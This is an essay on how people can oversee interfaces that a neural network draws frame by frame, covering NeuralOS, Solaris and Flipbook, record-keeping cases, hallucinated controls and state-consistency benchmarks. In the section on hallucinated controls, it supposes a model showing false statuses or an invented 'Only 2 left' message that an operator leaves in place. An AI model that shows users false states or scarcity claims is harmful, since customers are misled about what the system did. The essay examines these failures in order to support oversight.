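# Overseeing software interfaces that a model draws directly, with no code behind the screen

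## What ordinary software lets an overseer inspect

In a model-rendered interface, a neural network generates the screen as a person uses the software. The network receives the person's clicks and keystrokes and produces the next picture of the screen, and no one needs to have written code for that screen. On an ordinary website, programmers write code in advance that sets what will appear and what each button will do, and a browser runs it. Research prototypes of model-rendered interfaces came first. In *NeuralOS*, Rivard, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated a desktop operating system this way. A commercial model followed when the video-generation company Runway, in *Introducing Solaris* (2026), offered early access to a system that draws apps and websites frame by frame.

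Users, auditors, courts and other AI systems have reasons to check what software shows people and what it does with their clicks. Nearly all established methods examine material underneath the screen. That material is easiest to see in a familiar example, an ordinary web page with a "Cancel subscription" button.

### One button and what lies beneath it

A developer writes the button as a line of HTML, the markup language of web pages. In the simplest case, the line is `<button>Cancel subscription</button>`. The company's server sends the file containing it to anyone who opens the page, and the visitor's browser turns the file into the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree whose nodes stand for the page's headings, paragraphs, links and buttons. According to MDN's *Document Object Model (DOM)*, part of a standard reference for web developers, the browser builds this tree first and then displays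 the page from it. A program can therefore look up the node behind the button on the screen. The screen doesn't always match the tree, because styling rules can hide a node or lay something over it. Scripts can also rewrite the tree after the page has loaded, so an inspector who wants the current label has to look in the DOM and not in the file that the server sent.

The browser uses the DOM to build the accessibility tree, a machine-readable list of the page's elements for software that assists disabled users. MDN's *Accessibility tree* lists up to four properties for each object: a name, a description, a role (what kind of thing it is) and a state (such as whether a box is ticked). The cancel button has the role "button", the name "Cancel subscription" and a state showing that the keyboard can reach it. The Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree* gives the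 example of a "Post Comment" button. A screen reader, which speaks the page aloud for blind users, combines the button's role and name and announces "Post Comment button". Speech-recognition software uses the same role and name to find the button when a user says "Click Post Comment button".

So far the button has a label but does nothing. To make it respond, a developer attaches an event handler to the node, a function (usually in JavaScript) that the browser runs when someone clicks. A List Apart, a magazine for web designers, explains how this works with a screen reader. The screen reader calls an accessibility interface, which forwards the request to the browser, and the browser can raise the same click event that a mouse would have caused. To protect the user's privacy, the browser should not reveal to the handler where the click came from, so the button does the same thing for blind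 and sighted users.

The handler for a cancel button would normally send a network request to the back end, the conventional systems (accounts, payments, databases) where an action takes real effect. A subscription ends when a record in the company's database changes, whatever the screen shows. The server usually also logs the time, account, request and outcome, and this record may settle a dispute months later.

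An inspector can compare each of these layers with its neighbours. If the label reads "Cancel subscription" but the handler only opens a page of discount offers, a patient inspector can find the mismatch in the code, although developers often compress their JavaScript until it is barely readable. The browser receives the handler but not the company's server code, so the inspector needs the company's cooperation or a court order to find out what the server did with the request.

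### Who depends on which layer

Blind users depend on the accessibility tree, and search engine crawlers depend on the HTML and the DOM. Security reviewers read source code and handlers and watch the browser's outgoing requests. Lighthouse, Google's page-testing tool, automates some of this checking. Among other things, it verifies that every interactive element has a name that software can read. Chrome for Developers' *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready* (2026) describes Lighthouse's newest audits as deterministic, so the same page should get the same result each time.

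Those newest audits are for AI agents. A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by clicking and typing in its interface. In *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's guidance for web developers, Kulikowski and More list three main inputs for such an agent: a screenshot, the HTML and the accessibility tree. Each has a weakness. For example, an agent reading the HTML may see a generic container and not realize that styling and scripts have turned it into a button. An agent looking at a screenshot may find the button but have no information about what clicking it will do. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, prints an early Wikipedia page in all three forms. The accessibility tree has a numbered entry that labels "Preferences" as a link and marks it as clickable, while the screenshot shows only the word.

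People who build and test agents disagree about how much to rely on the accessibility tree. Chrome for Developers calls it the agents' "primary data model". *Building Browser Agents* (2025) prefers it to the raw DOM, which becomes impractical for realistic applications, but warns that many live sites have incomplete trees because nobody did the extra work, so some designs combine the tree with screenshots. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks across desktop, mobile and web, uses only screenshots for its main results because some applications may not expose clean structure. Overseers of ordinary software therefore sometimes already lack good structural information. A screen with no accessibility tree would not be new to computing, although it would be a large step backwards for the web.

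Regulators and courts can use an interface's pages and the documents about them as evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Amazon of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without their knowledge and making it hard for them to cancel. Amazon allegedly called the cancellation process "Iliad" internally, after Homer's poem about the long Trojan War, and Fortune (2025) reported that it took customers through multiple pages and options. The settlement included a civil penalty of $1 billion. An investigator can open the fixed pages of such a process one after another and can identify the people who designed it. According to the FTC, documents that came out before the trial showed that Amazon executives and employees knowingly discussed the problem.

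### Structure, program and record

Ordinary software gives an overseer a structure for the display (the DOM and the accessibility tree), a program that determines behaviour (the handler and the back-end code) and a record of what happened (the log and any saved copies of the screens). A model-rendered interface may lack all three. It helps to consider each loss separately, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Some partly or wholly conventional systems already lack just one of the three.

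The web developer Wes Bos built an experiment in which software converts a working web page into a picture, and an image model redraws the picture in whatever style the user asks for. The redrawn picture has no structure, but text fields, checkboxes and form submissions still work because the original page is still there underneath. The DOM describes only that original page, so if the image model garbled the word "Cancel" or painted in an extra button, the DOM would not show it.

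Google's *Simulating a neural operating system with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* describes the reverse case, in which a language model writes HTML for each new screen and the browser displays the elements as they arrive. The screen has a DOM, so a screen reader could find a "Cancel subscription" button in it. But no handler fixed in advance determines what happens after a click, so a reviewer could read every element on the screen and still not know what the button does. The model writes the next screen using a trace of the recent interaction, and Google's developers can adjust the length of that trace to trade off contextual accuracy against variability.

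Even when the page and program are conventional, a record of what a user saw can be missing. In *Snow et al v. Eventbrite, Inc* (2020), ticket buyers sued over refunds for events that Covid-19 had disrupted, and Eventbrite replied that they had accepted terms of service requiring arbitration. Eventbrite could show that accounts associated with two of the plaintiffs existed, but not for sure what one of them saw when she signed up, because it had several sign-up and purchase routes, each with its own page, as Mitchell explains in *You Have to Build a Time Machine* (2020). The court refused to send the case to arbitration. A year later, Eventbrite submitted screenshots of its check-out process, and the same judge ruled in its favour, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Ticket Seller Eventbrite Gets to Arbitrate Covid Refund Claims* (2021).

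Other companies have had the same problem. In *Dawson v. Target Corporation* (2025), a court in the same federal district did not accept a sign-up screen in use since 2022 as proof of what a customer had agreed to in 2014. Goldman writes in *If You Don't Keep Good Records, Don't Be Surprised* that PayPal apparently had no copy of its 2015 evidence in *White v. PayPal*. These companies showed the same page to many people, so a single dated copy would have been evidence for everyone who used it, but a screen that a model draws once for one person has no other copies to find.

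### How a network produces a screen

A diffusion model is a network trained to turn random noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at each of a series of steps. For video, such a model typically refines a whole clip at once. *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, an article on an earlier family of Runway models, contrasts this with frame-by-frame, or autoregressive, generation, in which the network makes each frame from the past frames and the latest input. Interaction depends on generating video frame by frame, because a finished clip cannot respond to a click that comes halfway through.

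Recent frames are not always enough to go on. Suppose someone minimises a window and works on something else for ten minutes: the latest pictures may contain no trace of it. The network therefore needs a latent state, the numbers inside the model that carry what it retains about the session so far. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Computers*, write the whole loop in two lines:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ, uₜ)

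xₜ₊₁ ∼ G(hₜ)

Here xₜ is the current picture of the screen, uₜ is the user's action and hₜ is the latent state. The function F combines the old state, the picture and the action into a new state. The function G turns that state into a probability distribution over possible next pictures, and the model samples one of them. Both functions come from training on recordings of people or programs using computers; nobody writes them by hand.

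For an overseer, a good deal follows from those two lines. The next picture is a draw from a distribution, so the same click in the same state can lead to different screens unless the operator also fixes the random numbers. And hₜ is a long list of unlabelled numbers. An inspector who wants to know whether the subscription is still active has no field called "status" to look up. (Engineers also use "latent" for the compressed form in which many of these models handle images. NeuralOS, for instance, shrinks each screen eightfold in height and width before it does any prediction. That is a way of storing a picture, where the latent state is a kind of memory.)

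A world model is a network that predicts how an environment, such as a road, a game or a screen, will change in response to actions. Runway uses the term "interface world model" for a model that generates both the look and the behaviour of an interface from what the user does. Because it predicts what the screen will show, a model trained on enough recordings of people cancelling things could draw a convincing confirmation page when someone clicks "Cancel subscription", whether or not any request has gone to a back end.

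### Four degrees of departure from written software

In the mildest case, a model picks components from a fixed catalogue of buttons, menus and forms that developers have already written and tested. A cancel button would keep its known handler, and the model would choose only whether and where to show it. The system in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. Before writing a page, it describes each component as a finite state machine, (S, E, δ, s₀), where S is the set of possible states, E is the set of events a user can trigger, δ gives the next state for each state and event, and s₀ is the starting state. For a cancel button, S might contain "active", "confirming" and "cancelled", and a reviewer could check whether a user can get from "active" to "cancelled" and how many clicks it takes. The system can also use ready-made clocks,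 maps and calculators. However, a language model still writes the final code, and that code is scored against criteria that a language model devised for the request, which is a much weaker check than a proof that the page follows its state machine.

Systems that write code on the fly do not use the catalogue. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, now in Google's Gemini app and Google Search, in which a model answers a question by writing a complete web page, with HTML, styling and JavaScript, and sending it to the user's browser. The page can have every browser layer described above, including a DOM and event handlers, but the model writes it for a single request, sometimes taking a minute or more, and no reviewer sees the code before the user gets the page. Google's simulated operating system goes further, since its model writes a new screen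 at each step.

Solaris removes the code but keeps some text. A language model interprets the user's requests and writes text prompts that specify what clicks and drags mean in a given scene, and a video model draws the result. Flipbook, a visual browser that Fast Company Middle East describes, is roughly similar. It works out what the user clicked on and draws a new page with no HTML in it. Runway presents the lack of an intermediate representation (a structured description, such as code or a component list, that exists before the pixels do) as the main attraction, because translating a design into code loses visual detail. That may well be true, but screen readers, reviewers and many agents depend on that representation, and Runway itself lists support for screen readers among the problems still open.

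In the most extreme case, a learned runtime replaces the program altogether. Zhuge and colleagues write that the "source of truth" in a conventional computer is its explicit programs and machine state, while in a neural computer it is the capabilities and state inside the network. If a subscription existed only inside the network, an overseer would have no database entry to check to see whether it had ended. Nobody runs subscriptions this way, and the prototypes in *Neural Computers* worked from logged inputs rather than with live users, so replacing the program entirely is mostly a research aim for now.

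| Degree | Structure for the display | Program that fixes behaviour | Record of what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components from a fixed catalogue | Present | Present, and open to review in advance | Easy to keep: the component list and the server log |
| Code written on the fly | Present, of uneven quality | Present, but new for each request or even each screen | Requires saving the code from every session |
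| Pixels under a language model's written instructions | Absent | Absent; written prompts guide the result without fixing it | Prompts and clicks can go in a log; the screen survives only as images |
| Learned runtime | Absent | Absent; trained weights and latent state take its place | Inputs and images only, with no server log unless someone connects a back end |

The last column depends much more on the operator's choices than the other two do. The operator of a model-rendered interface can save the frames and clicks together, at a cost. If the interface has a real back end, its log will still record whether a cancellation request arrived, but not what the customer saw at the time. Eventbrite lost its first motion because it lacked a record of what the customer saw.

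## How a model draws an interface without code

How useful a record an operator can keep depends on what the system produces before it draws the screen. If the system writes text first, the operator can save that text and read it later, but a system that goes straight from clicks to pixels may leave little to save except the inputs and the pictures. Five systems from 2025 and 2026 show how much the designs differ.

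### Writing a new page for every click

The prototype that Google described in June 2025 is closest to the ordinary web. It imitates a computer desktop, and a fast language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, writes the HTML for each screen. The model receives a short structured record of what the user just did, along with a fixed set of written rules that Google calls the "UI constitution". These rules cover the styling, the format of the home screen and how to embed things such as maps.

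Google's example of such a record comes from a notepad. When the user presses "Save Note", the record lists the button's identifier and label, the kind of interaction, the application and the full text of the note. The model receives this record and writes the next screen. Google mentions no file system behind the desktop, so "saving" apparently means adding the note's text to a prompt. A later screen can show the note only if that text is still in the model's input or the system has kept a copy of a screen that contained it.

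By default the model generates each screen from scratch, so a user who opens the same folder twice may find entirely different contents. An optional cache prevents this by storing each screen generated during a session and showing it again when the user returns. But the cache doesn't keep track of what is in the folder, so if the user added a file after the screen was stored, that screen would be out of date unless the system replaced it. Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how much chance enters its output, would also make the screens more consistent, but Google warns that quality may suffer.

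An overseer could read almost everything that passes through this prototype: the constitution, the click records and the HTML of every screen. Anyone who saved all of it could reconstruct what the user saw quite closely. Predicting the next screen is much harder, because the constitution mostly governs appearance. To predict what "Save Note" will do, an overseer would have to press it many times and see how the model usually responds.

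### Learning a desktop from recordings

NeuralOS, a simulated desktop from Rivard and colleagues, turns a click into a picture without producing any text in between. It learned from recordings of a real computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, at a low resolution of 512 × 384 pixels and with only four applications. The team made 122,000 recordings of 30 seconds each, or about 1,000 hours. In 2,000 of them, a computer-use agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, explored the desktop by working through everything it could click on. In the other 120,000, a script moved the mouse and pressed keys at random.

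The random recordings were meant to correct an error the model made when it learned only from the agent. It associated moving the cursor towards a window's close button with the window closing, even if no click followed, presumably because the agent had nearly always clicked once it got there. A code review could not have found this error, because nobody had written a rule that closed windows early. The final model still makes some mistakes when the cursor moves to a "Close Tab" button without a click.

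For each new frame, NeuralOS receives the cursor's position, the state of the mouse buttons and the keys that the user has pressed or released. A recurrent network, which carries a memory of fixed size from one frame to the next, combines these inputs with the previous frame and updates the memory. A diffusion renderer then uses the network's output to draw the new frame in only two steps. The recurrent network has 2.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the renderer has 263 million. The system can draw 18 frames a second on one high-end Nvidia chip.

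The team first tried a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but it needed more memory as the session grew longer and eventually ran out. The recurrent network needs the same amount after 17 minutes as after four seconds. But a fixed-size memory makes oversight harder, because it can't hold every past input and an inspector can't scroll back through it to find out when something changed.

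Drawing the cursor in the right place turned out to need special help. The programmers added a map with one value for each cell (i, j) of the compressed picture (8 × 8 screen pixels), calculated from the cursor's position (x, y):

M(i, j) = exp(−[(i − x/8)² + (j − y/8)²] / 2)

The map's value is 1 at the cursor and falls to about 0.61 one cell away, so the renderer receives a soft bright spot where the cursor should be. With this map, the drawn cursor was off by an average of 1.6 pixels horizontally and 1.4 vertically. In an earlier version without it, the errors were 130 and 96 pixels, not much better than random placement. The precision comes largely from a formula that people wrote, so it is little evidence of whether the button under the cursor works.

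A better measure is how well NeuralOS predicts substantial changes to the screen, such as when a menu opens. Rivard and colleagues sorted these changes into 73 groups and found that the model's next picture fell into the same group as the real one 37.7% of the time. Always guessing the most common group would have scored 1.4%. Some of the mismatches are harmless, since the time a real window takes to close can also vary by a few frames. The model was also accurate at opening and closing the four applications when the team tested those separately. Still, 37.7% is low given how convincing NeuralOS looks. People who were shown clips of up to 20 seconds from NeuralOS and the real desktop side by side were only slightly better than chance at telling which was real.

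An overseer of NeuralOS could save the inputs and the pictures, but would find little to inspect between them. In the public demo, the whole desktop is one node in the DOM, an HTML canvas, which is a blank rectangle that scripts can paint on. A log of what the user did would also differ from a log of what the model received. The demo drops some mouse movements to keep up, and when the user stops moving the mouse, it resends the last cursor position every 67 milliseconds so that slow events such as Firefox opening can finish.

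The team first trained the recurrent network alone to predict the next compressed picture. At that stage, its output could be decoded directly into a blurry but plausible screen. They then trained it together with the renderer, scoring only the final picture and not whether the intermediate output stayed readable. The demo still has a hidden debugging option that decodes the recurrent network's output without the renderer, but it now produces degraded frames. Developers who want an inspectable state will probably have to train for one.

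The training recordings are the nearest thing NeuralOS has to source code, but they can include things that never happened. Rivard and colleagues fabricated recordings of Doom, a 1993 shooting game that no one had installed on the recorded computers. They pasted a Doom icon into desktop screenshots, inserted fake double-clicks, spliced in footage of the game with the matching keystrokes, and ended each sequence by returning to the desktop. After training on this material, NeuralOS let users launch the game, walk around, shoot and quit. An auditor with access to the recordings could have found the fabricated ones, but a list of the programs on the original computers would not have included Doom.

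### Sampling the next screen

In April 2026, Zhuge and colleagues at Meta AI and the Saudi university KAUST described this kind of system in the general form quoted earlier. F updates the latent state hₜ, and the model samples the next picture from the distribution G(hₜ). A session starts from a first picture x₀ and an initial state h₀. In NeuralOS, the recurrent network roughly corresponds to F and the renderer to G.

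Sampling makes some faults hard to catch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone clicks "Cancel subscription" and G gives 98% of its probability to pictures that read "Cancelled" and 2% to pictures that still read "Active". One customer in 50 would see the wrong screen, although all 50 did the same thing and nothing had broken. An auditor who tried the button once would probably see nothing wrong. Even after 50 tries, the auditor would have about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of never having seen the wrong screen.

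In Zhuge and colleagues' prototypes, an existing video generator, Wan2.1, performs both functions. Its main network updates a compressed form of the video, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Unlike NeuralOS, which has a memory separate from its compressed pictures, the prototypes use the compressed video as their memory. No other part of the prototypes holds a list of open files or the contents of a text field.

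There are two prototypes, trained separately. One draws a terminal, the text-only window in which programmers type commands. It learned from about 1,100 hours of publicly shared recordings and about 128,000 shorter scripted sessions. It receives the first picture and a written description of the session, then generates the rest of the pictures. The other prototype draws a desktop from mouse and keyboard actions. It learned from about 1,400 hours of random activity and 110 hours in which Claude pursued goals.

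Training on 110 hours of Claude's sessions produced more realistic video than training on either slow or fast random activity, which together ran to 1,400 hours. On a standard measure of how far generated video differs from real video, where lower is better, the model trained on Claude's sessions scored 14.7, against 20.4 for slow random activity and 48.2 for fast. This can be consistent with NeuralOS, where an agent's recordings taught the model a false association. A score for overall resemblance would hardly change if a window closed a moment before the click, though a user might well notice.

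A bigger reservation is that the desktop model's inputs came from a log of a real computer, not from a live user. If the model drew a dialog box in the wrong place, the next recorded click still landed where the real box had been. A live user would click on the misplaced box instead, sending the model an input that no recording contained. The tests therefore measure how closely the model can imitate a recorded session, but not whether someone could get anything done with it.

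### Pages painted as pictures

Flipbook, a prototype that three engineers released in April 2026, does use language to produce its pages, but it shows the user no text in a form that software could read. A user types a topic, the system gathers information from the web and the model's own knowledge, and an image model then draws an illustrated page. The image model also draws all the text as pixels, with nothing laid over the picture, according to the makers' FAQ, reproduced in beSpacific's *Flipbook*. The makers admit that it sometimes draws words imperfectly or in the wrong place.

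Flipbook has no links, and it makes the destination of a click only after the person clicks. An ordinary link has an address that anyone can look up beforehand. A person who clicks on a ticket price might want to buy the ticket or find out why it is so expensive, and the system has to guess which.

Noqta's *Flipbook Prototype Streams Every Pixel from AI, Replaces HTML* (2026) reports that clicking on a price in the launch demonstration opened a booking panel. Zain Shah, one of Flipbook's creators, acknowledged in Fast Company Middle East's *Apple's HyperCard comes back to life* that Flipbook could not yet take real actions such as booking a trip, so the panel was presumably only an image.

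Flipbook is also less of a continuous stream than the publicity suggested. Noqta, a web agency, reports a wait of roughly 40 seconds per page and notes that Shah acknowledged speeding up or editing many of the demonstration clips. dev.ua describes the wait as a few seconds. The moving version, which streams video from a separate model, is optional, and it failed to connect when Fast Company's reviewer tried it. Shah called Flipbook a "house of cards of APIs and open models tied together with duct tape". The slowness makes record-keeping easier, because an operator who saves one image per click has most of what the user saw, at least while the animation is off.

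The steps that produce those images may also generate useful text. Flipbook's makers have published little about its internals, but an independent copy listed on Ecosyste.ms works in steps that would be easy to log. A model that can interpret images turns the clicked region into a phrase. A model from the same family then searches the web and plans the next page before the image model draws it. An overseer could read the phrase to see how the system had interpreted the click, and the plan and search results to see what the next page was meant to show.

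The drawn page can still be wrong. When Fast Company's reviewer explored Madrid's Retiro park in Flipbook, it drew the park's statue of the Fallen Angel, but the drawing looked nothing like the original. Clicking on the statue opened a page with good drawings of the real one. Flipbook could evidently draw the statue, so a log of its sources would not necessarily have revealed the earlier error.

### One model decides and another draws

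Solaris is meant to allow continuous interaction. It derives from Gen-4.5, a video generator that Runway had already turned into an interactive model, as the company described in *Introducing GWM-1* (2025). A standard video generator takes seconds or minutes to make a clip, but an interface stops feeling interactive when the delay exceeds about half a second. In *Solaris*, Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues (2026) describe three stages of training to close that gap. They first taught the model to generate video one frame at a time. They then distilled it, training a fast version to do in a few steps what the slow one did in dozens. Finally, they trained the fast version on its own output.

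That last stage deals with a problem that all frame-by-frame systems share. In ordinary training, a model continues from real frames, but in use it continues from frames it generated itself, and small errors in those build up. NeuralOS had earlier addressed the same problem by replacing the latest real frame with a generated one 5% of the time during part of its training.

Solaris's language model writes the prompts that define what clicks and drags mean. It also holds the state of the session and decides whether an action should change the current scene or lead to a new one. In Runway's example, the screen shows an X-ray of a hand, and the same drag can either zoom in on the wrist or measure the hand. Someone with only the opening picture and the mouse movements would need the prompt to tell which was supposed to happen. These prompts are therefore the closest thing Solaris has to event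 handlers.

They are also valuable because Solaris has no original to compare it with. Researchers could calculate NeuralOS's 37.7% only because they could compare it with the real Ubuntu desktop. Alaluf and colleagues regard the absence of a reference program as a strength, since the interface isn't limited to what existing software can do. But without one, an auditor can judge correct behaviour only against the written instructions and the operator's promises. The paper does not identify the recordings Solaris learned from, so an outsider can't look for the equivalent of the Doom footage.

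### What the written instructions leave out

Alaluf and colleagues illustrate Solaris with a virtual clothing store. The user drags a pair of red shoes and then a blue shirt onto a picture of themselves, and each item changes how they look in the picture and goes into the cart. If the operator had saved a prompt such as "when the user drags an item onto the figure, show them wearing it and add it to the cart", an overseer could learn a lot from it. An additional instruction to put an insurance plan in the cart would be strong evidence against the operator.

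The prompt would still be only a partial record. It may leave out much of what matters to a customer, such as how large the price appears on screen or whether the button for removing an item stands out from the background. The renderer fills in these details from what it learned in training. It also takes the user's clicks and drags as direct input for each frame. The text specifies what a drag means in the scene, but the scene's response to a particular drag is never put into words.

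The paper describes the language model sending prompts to the renderer, but mentions no check that the finished frames match those prompts. Alaluf and colleagues' user study asked people which of two results they preferred, so it did not measure how often Solaris departed from its instructions.

The terminal prototype in *Neural Computers* offers indirect evidence of how closely a model's picture follows its text prompt. Zhuge and colleagues gave the model descriptions of the same recordings at different levels of detail and compared the screens it drew with the real ones. With general summaries, the typical error was about 8% of the full brightness range (21.9 decibels on the paper's logarithmic scale of image quality). With near-transcripts of the screen, averaging 76 words, it fell to about 4.5% (26.9 decibels). Even the lower error is not small for a terminal, where most of the picture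 is plain background and a few wrong pixels can change a character. Solaris is newer and may follow its prompts better, but they would have to be very detailed before anyone could treat them as a transcript of the screen.

Finally, the language model and the renderer each have their own version of the session, and the two can differ. The language model's version may have three items in the cart while the renderer has drawn only two, perhaps because one disappeared from the picture a few hundred frames earlier. An operator who connected a payment system would have to decide which version to charge for, and the customer has seen only the drawn one. The prompts are worth saving, but to detect such a mismatch, the operator would need to log them with the frames and inputs, all timestamped.

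### Runway's own list of limits, and what people can use today

Runway says Solaris is best at background motion, clicking and dragging, and moving between scenes, and that stable, legible text remains one of the hardest problems. This weakness matters because prices, terms and button labels are all text. Runway suggests a hybrid in which image models draw the text-heavy screens when a short pause is acceptable. On those screens, Solaris would work rather like Flipbook.

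Runway writes that in teaching or shopping "a convincing wrong answer is worse than no answer". Its current safeguard is to let an operator compose the starting frame from real product photographs and reference material. This helps at first, but after ten minutes of use, a coat on the screen may be thousands of generated frames away from its photograph. Runway is researching ways to supply verified images, product data and documents throughout the session, which would be a stronger safeguard. Coherence over long sessions and support for screen readers are also open problems.

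When Runway announced Solaris on August 31, 2026, it offered only a form for requesting early access and said it was working with partners on a public launch. There has been no sign of a launch since. In October the company's home page, *Building Real-World Intelligence*, listed platforms for creative work, developers and robotics, but not Solaris. In November its list of *Research Papers* had nothing on Solaris after the original paper. Three days after announcing Solaris, Runway previewed another real-time model in *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), but that model generates scenes to explore, and interfaces are only a possible future use.

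The nearest rival to appear since then also generates scenes. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026), a research preview from November, streams up to 15 generated frames a second to a browser while the user steers a camera through a 3D world. It doesn't involve tasks such as filling in forms or cancelling subscriptions. Outside researchers who want to examine a model-rendered interface closely can most easily start with NeuralOS, because its code and weights are public. NeuralOS is an easier case to study than Solaris because it imitates an existing desktop, so researchers can check its output against the original.

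## Hallucinated controls and forgotten state

If NeuralOS draws a file that the real Ubuntu desktop lacks, the file is an error. Solaris has no original to compare against, so judging whether its screens are false requires a different test. Suppose it adds an unrequested "Gift wrap" button to a clothing store. The button might be a good idea, and it is false only if the store has no way to wrap gifts.

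A hallucinated control is a control, status or result that appears on screen but does not correspond to any real function or fact. To check for one, an overseer compares what an ordinary user would understand the item to mean with whatever would make it true. A button is compared with what the back end can do, and a message such as "Payment sent" with the back end's record of the payment. A lesson on how wood burns is compared with how wood actually burns. In a system like Solaris, a screen is therefore false when it would lead a user to believe that the back end can do or has done something that it cannot do or has not done.

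Nobody can therefore identify a hallucinated control from the picture alone. If the store starts offering gift wrap next week, the same picture becomes accurate. The definition also has borderline cases, because people understand screens differently. Flipbook's booking panel was only an illustration to anyone who knew it could not book trips, but someone else might have left thinking they had a reservation.

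The word "hallucination" comes from research on language models. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), a study of automatic interface prototyping, applies it to output that is fluent and plausible but wrong or unsupported by the relevant sources. The study's software checks each generated component against the specification of Material Design, a standard set of interface parts, and accepts only valid configurations. This check would stop a model from inventing a new kind of button, but it would not show whether a valid button does anything.

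### Five errors, and two things they resemble

The simplest error is a control with no function, such as Flipbook's booking panel. A control can also do something other than what its label says. For example, a customer clicks "Pause subscription", and the operator's system cancels the subscription. A false status reports an event that never happened, such as "Saved" above a note that no system has stored. A wrong value differs from the record or fact it should report, as when a cart shows a total of $58 for items that cost $85.

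Finally, a control can disappear. *GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that simulate phone apps, gives the example of a home screen that a model redrew without the icon of the app the user needed. The omission suggests that the option does not exist, though it is not strictly a hallucinated control, since nothing false is on display. It may be the hardest of the five errors to notice, because a user cannot discover the problem by clicking a missing button.

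To the user, a hallucinated "Saved" looks the same as an ordinary bug or a lie, but its cause is different. A bug is a mistake in written code, such as a line that shows "Saved" before the server replies. A reviewer can find that line, reproduce the fault and fix it for everyone. A hallucinated "Saved" comes from patterns the model learned in training, so there is no such line to find, and the message may not appear the next time.

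Deception requires a person or organisation that wants users to believe something false. If an operator's prompt tells the model to show "Only 2 left" whatever the stock level, the operator is deceiving customers through a model that is following its instructions. The case is harder if the model keeps inventing "Only 2 left" and the operator finds out, sees sales go up and leaves it alone. Although the display hasn't changed, the hallucination has then become something close to deception.

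AI agents can also make the opposite error and misread a screen that is fine. *HalluClear* (2026), a study of hallucinations in agents that operate software, describes an agent whose reasoning referred to a "Back" button in an empty corner of the screen. An auditor who sends an agent to look for hallucinated controls therefore needs the saved frames as well as the agent's report.

### The state that a screen leaves out

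Most of what an app stores is off screen at any given moment. Fu and colleagues write this as a hidden state sₜ, which includes the installed apps, the settings, the pages the user can go back to and anything the user has created. When the user takes an action aₜ, the real environment E produces both a new state and a new screen o:

(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = E(sₜ, aₜ)

A model W that simulates the app has less to work with:

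ôₜ₊₁ = W(Hₜ, aₜ)

The hat marks a generated screen. Hₜ is the history (o₀, a₀, ô₁, …, aₜ₋₁, ôₜ), which starts with one real screen and then alternates between the user's actions and the model's generated screens. (Hₜ is different from hₜ, a network's latent state, which may store a summary of Hₜ.) The model never receives sₜ, so it has to infer from earlier screens and actions what the next screen should preserve.

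Fu and colleagues use this setting to define contextual consistency, which means that one continuous app could have produced all the screens in a session. More precisely, there must be some plausible sequence of hidden states, s₀ to s_T, such that each generated screen is a view of the state at that moment and the user could carry out each action in that state.

A short session with a notes app shows how the definition works:

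| Step | Generated screen | User's next action | What the hidden state must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Empty list of notes | Taps "New note" | No notes |
| 1 | Blank note | Types "Call the bank" | An empty draft |
| 2 | Note with the text | Taps "Save" | A draft with the text |
| 3 | List with one note, marked "Saved" | Goes to the home screen | One stored note |
| 4 | Home screen | Opens the notes app | One stored note |
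| 5 | Empty list of notes | | No notes |

Each of these screens would look normal on its own. The problem is between steps 4 and 5, because opening an app does not delete notes. The word "plausible" matters because someone could conceivably have deleted the note from another device at that moment.

The inconsistency proves that at least one of the screens is false, but not which one. If no system ever stored the note, the empty list at the end is correct and "Saved" was the hallucination. It would be worse for an overseer if the model kept drawing the note every time the user came back, because the session would be consistent even though the back end had stored nothing. Checking for contextual consistency can expose some false screens, but it cannot show that a screen is true.

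### Why notes go missing

By step 4 the screen shows the home page, with no trace of the note. A model that receives just the current screen and the next action has the same input whether or not the user saved anything. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The GUI Is Not the State*, call this state aliasing. They built 800 pairs of sessions in real Android apps. Both sessions in a pair end on the same screen with the same next action, but the correct next screen differs because something different happened earlier. In one example, the user has moved a file and the change is no longer visible. Other pairs involve the contents of the clipboard, the order of a list or a running timer.

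Liu and colleagues also prove that no model can avoid this problem without more information. The two histories give the model identical inputs, so it has to make the same prediction for both, even if the correct distributions of next screens, P_A and P_B, differ. Its smallest possible average error, measured as extra log loss, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P_A and P_B. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it is one bit when the histories are equally likely and lead to completely different screens. More training data or a bigger network would not reduce this minimum error.

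Giving the model the earlier history helps only partly. Liu and colleagues found that even when the history states what happened, a model can still apply the result to the wrong object, so the wrong file appears to have moved. They tested models that write HTML or text descriptions, so their results are only indirect evidence about systems that draw pixels. The argument about missing information, however, applies to both.

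More direct evidence comes from NeuralOS, which does have a memory. Rivard and colleagues created a new folder inside Documents, closed the file manager and reopened it after a delay. They had trained the model on 500 examples of this task with a delay of eight frames, and on 500 examples in which nobody created a folder. The folder was missing in 48% of cases after 64 frames (about four seconds), 40% after 128 frames and 38% after 256 frames (about 17 seconds). When nobody had created a folder, the model drew one in at most 3% of cases.

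Rivard and colleagues take this as evidence of long-term memory. It is some evidence, because a model with no memory could not tell the two situations apart. But for someone who has just created a folder, losing it more than a third of the time is still terrible. The losses did not increase with the delay, which may mean that the folder often never entered the model's memory. If so, a longer memory would not help much. In this test, the model lost real things far more often than it invented false ones.

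### Convincing screens that lead nowhere

Fu and colleagues tested 12 models in two ways. For the offline test, they took 500 recordings of people completing tasks on real phones, each with 5 to 20 steps. The model received the first real screen, then generated every later one from its own output as the recorded actions continued. For the online test, they wrote 200 tasks across 30 apps, including shopping, finance and messaging apps, and checked by hand that a person could complete each one on an emulated Android phone. In this test, a computer-use agent run by GPT-5.5 chose its own actions on the screens the model drew.

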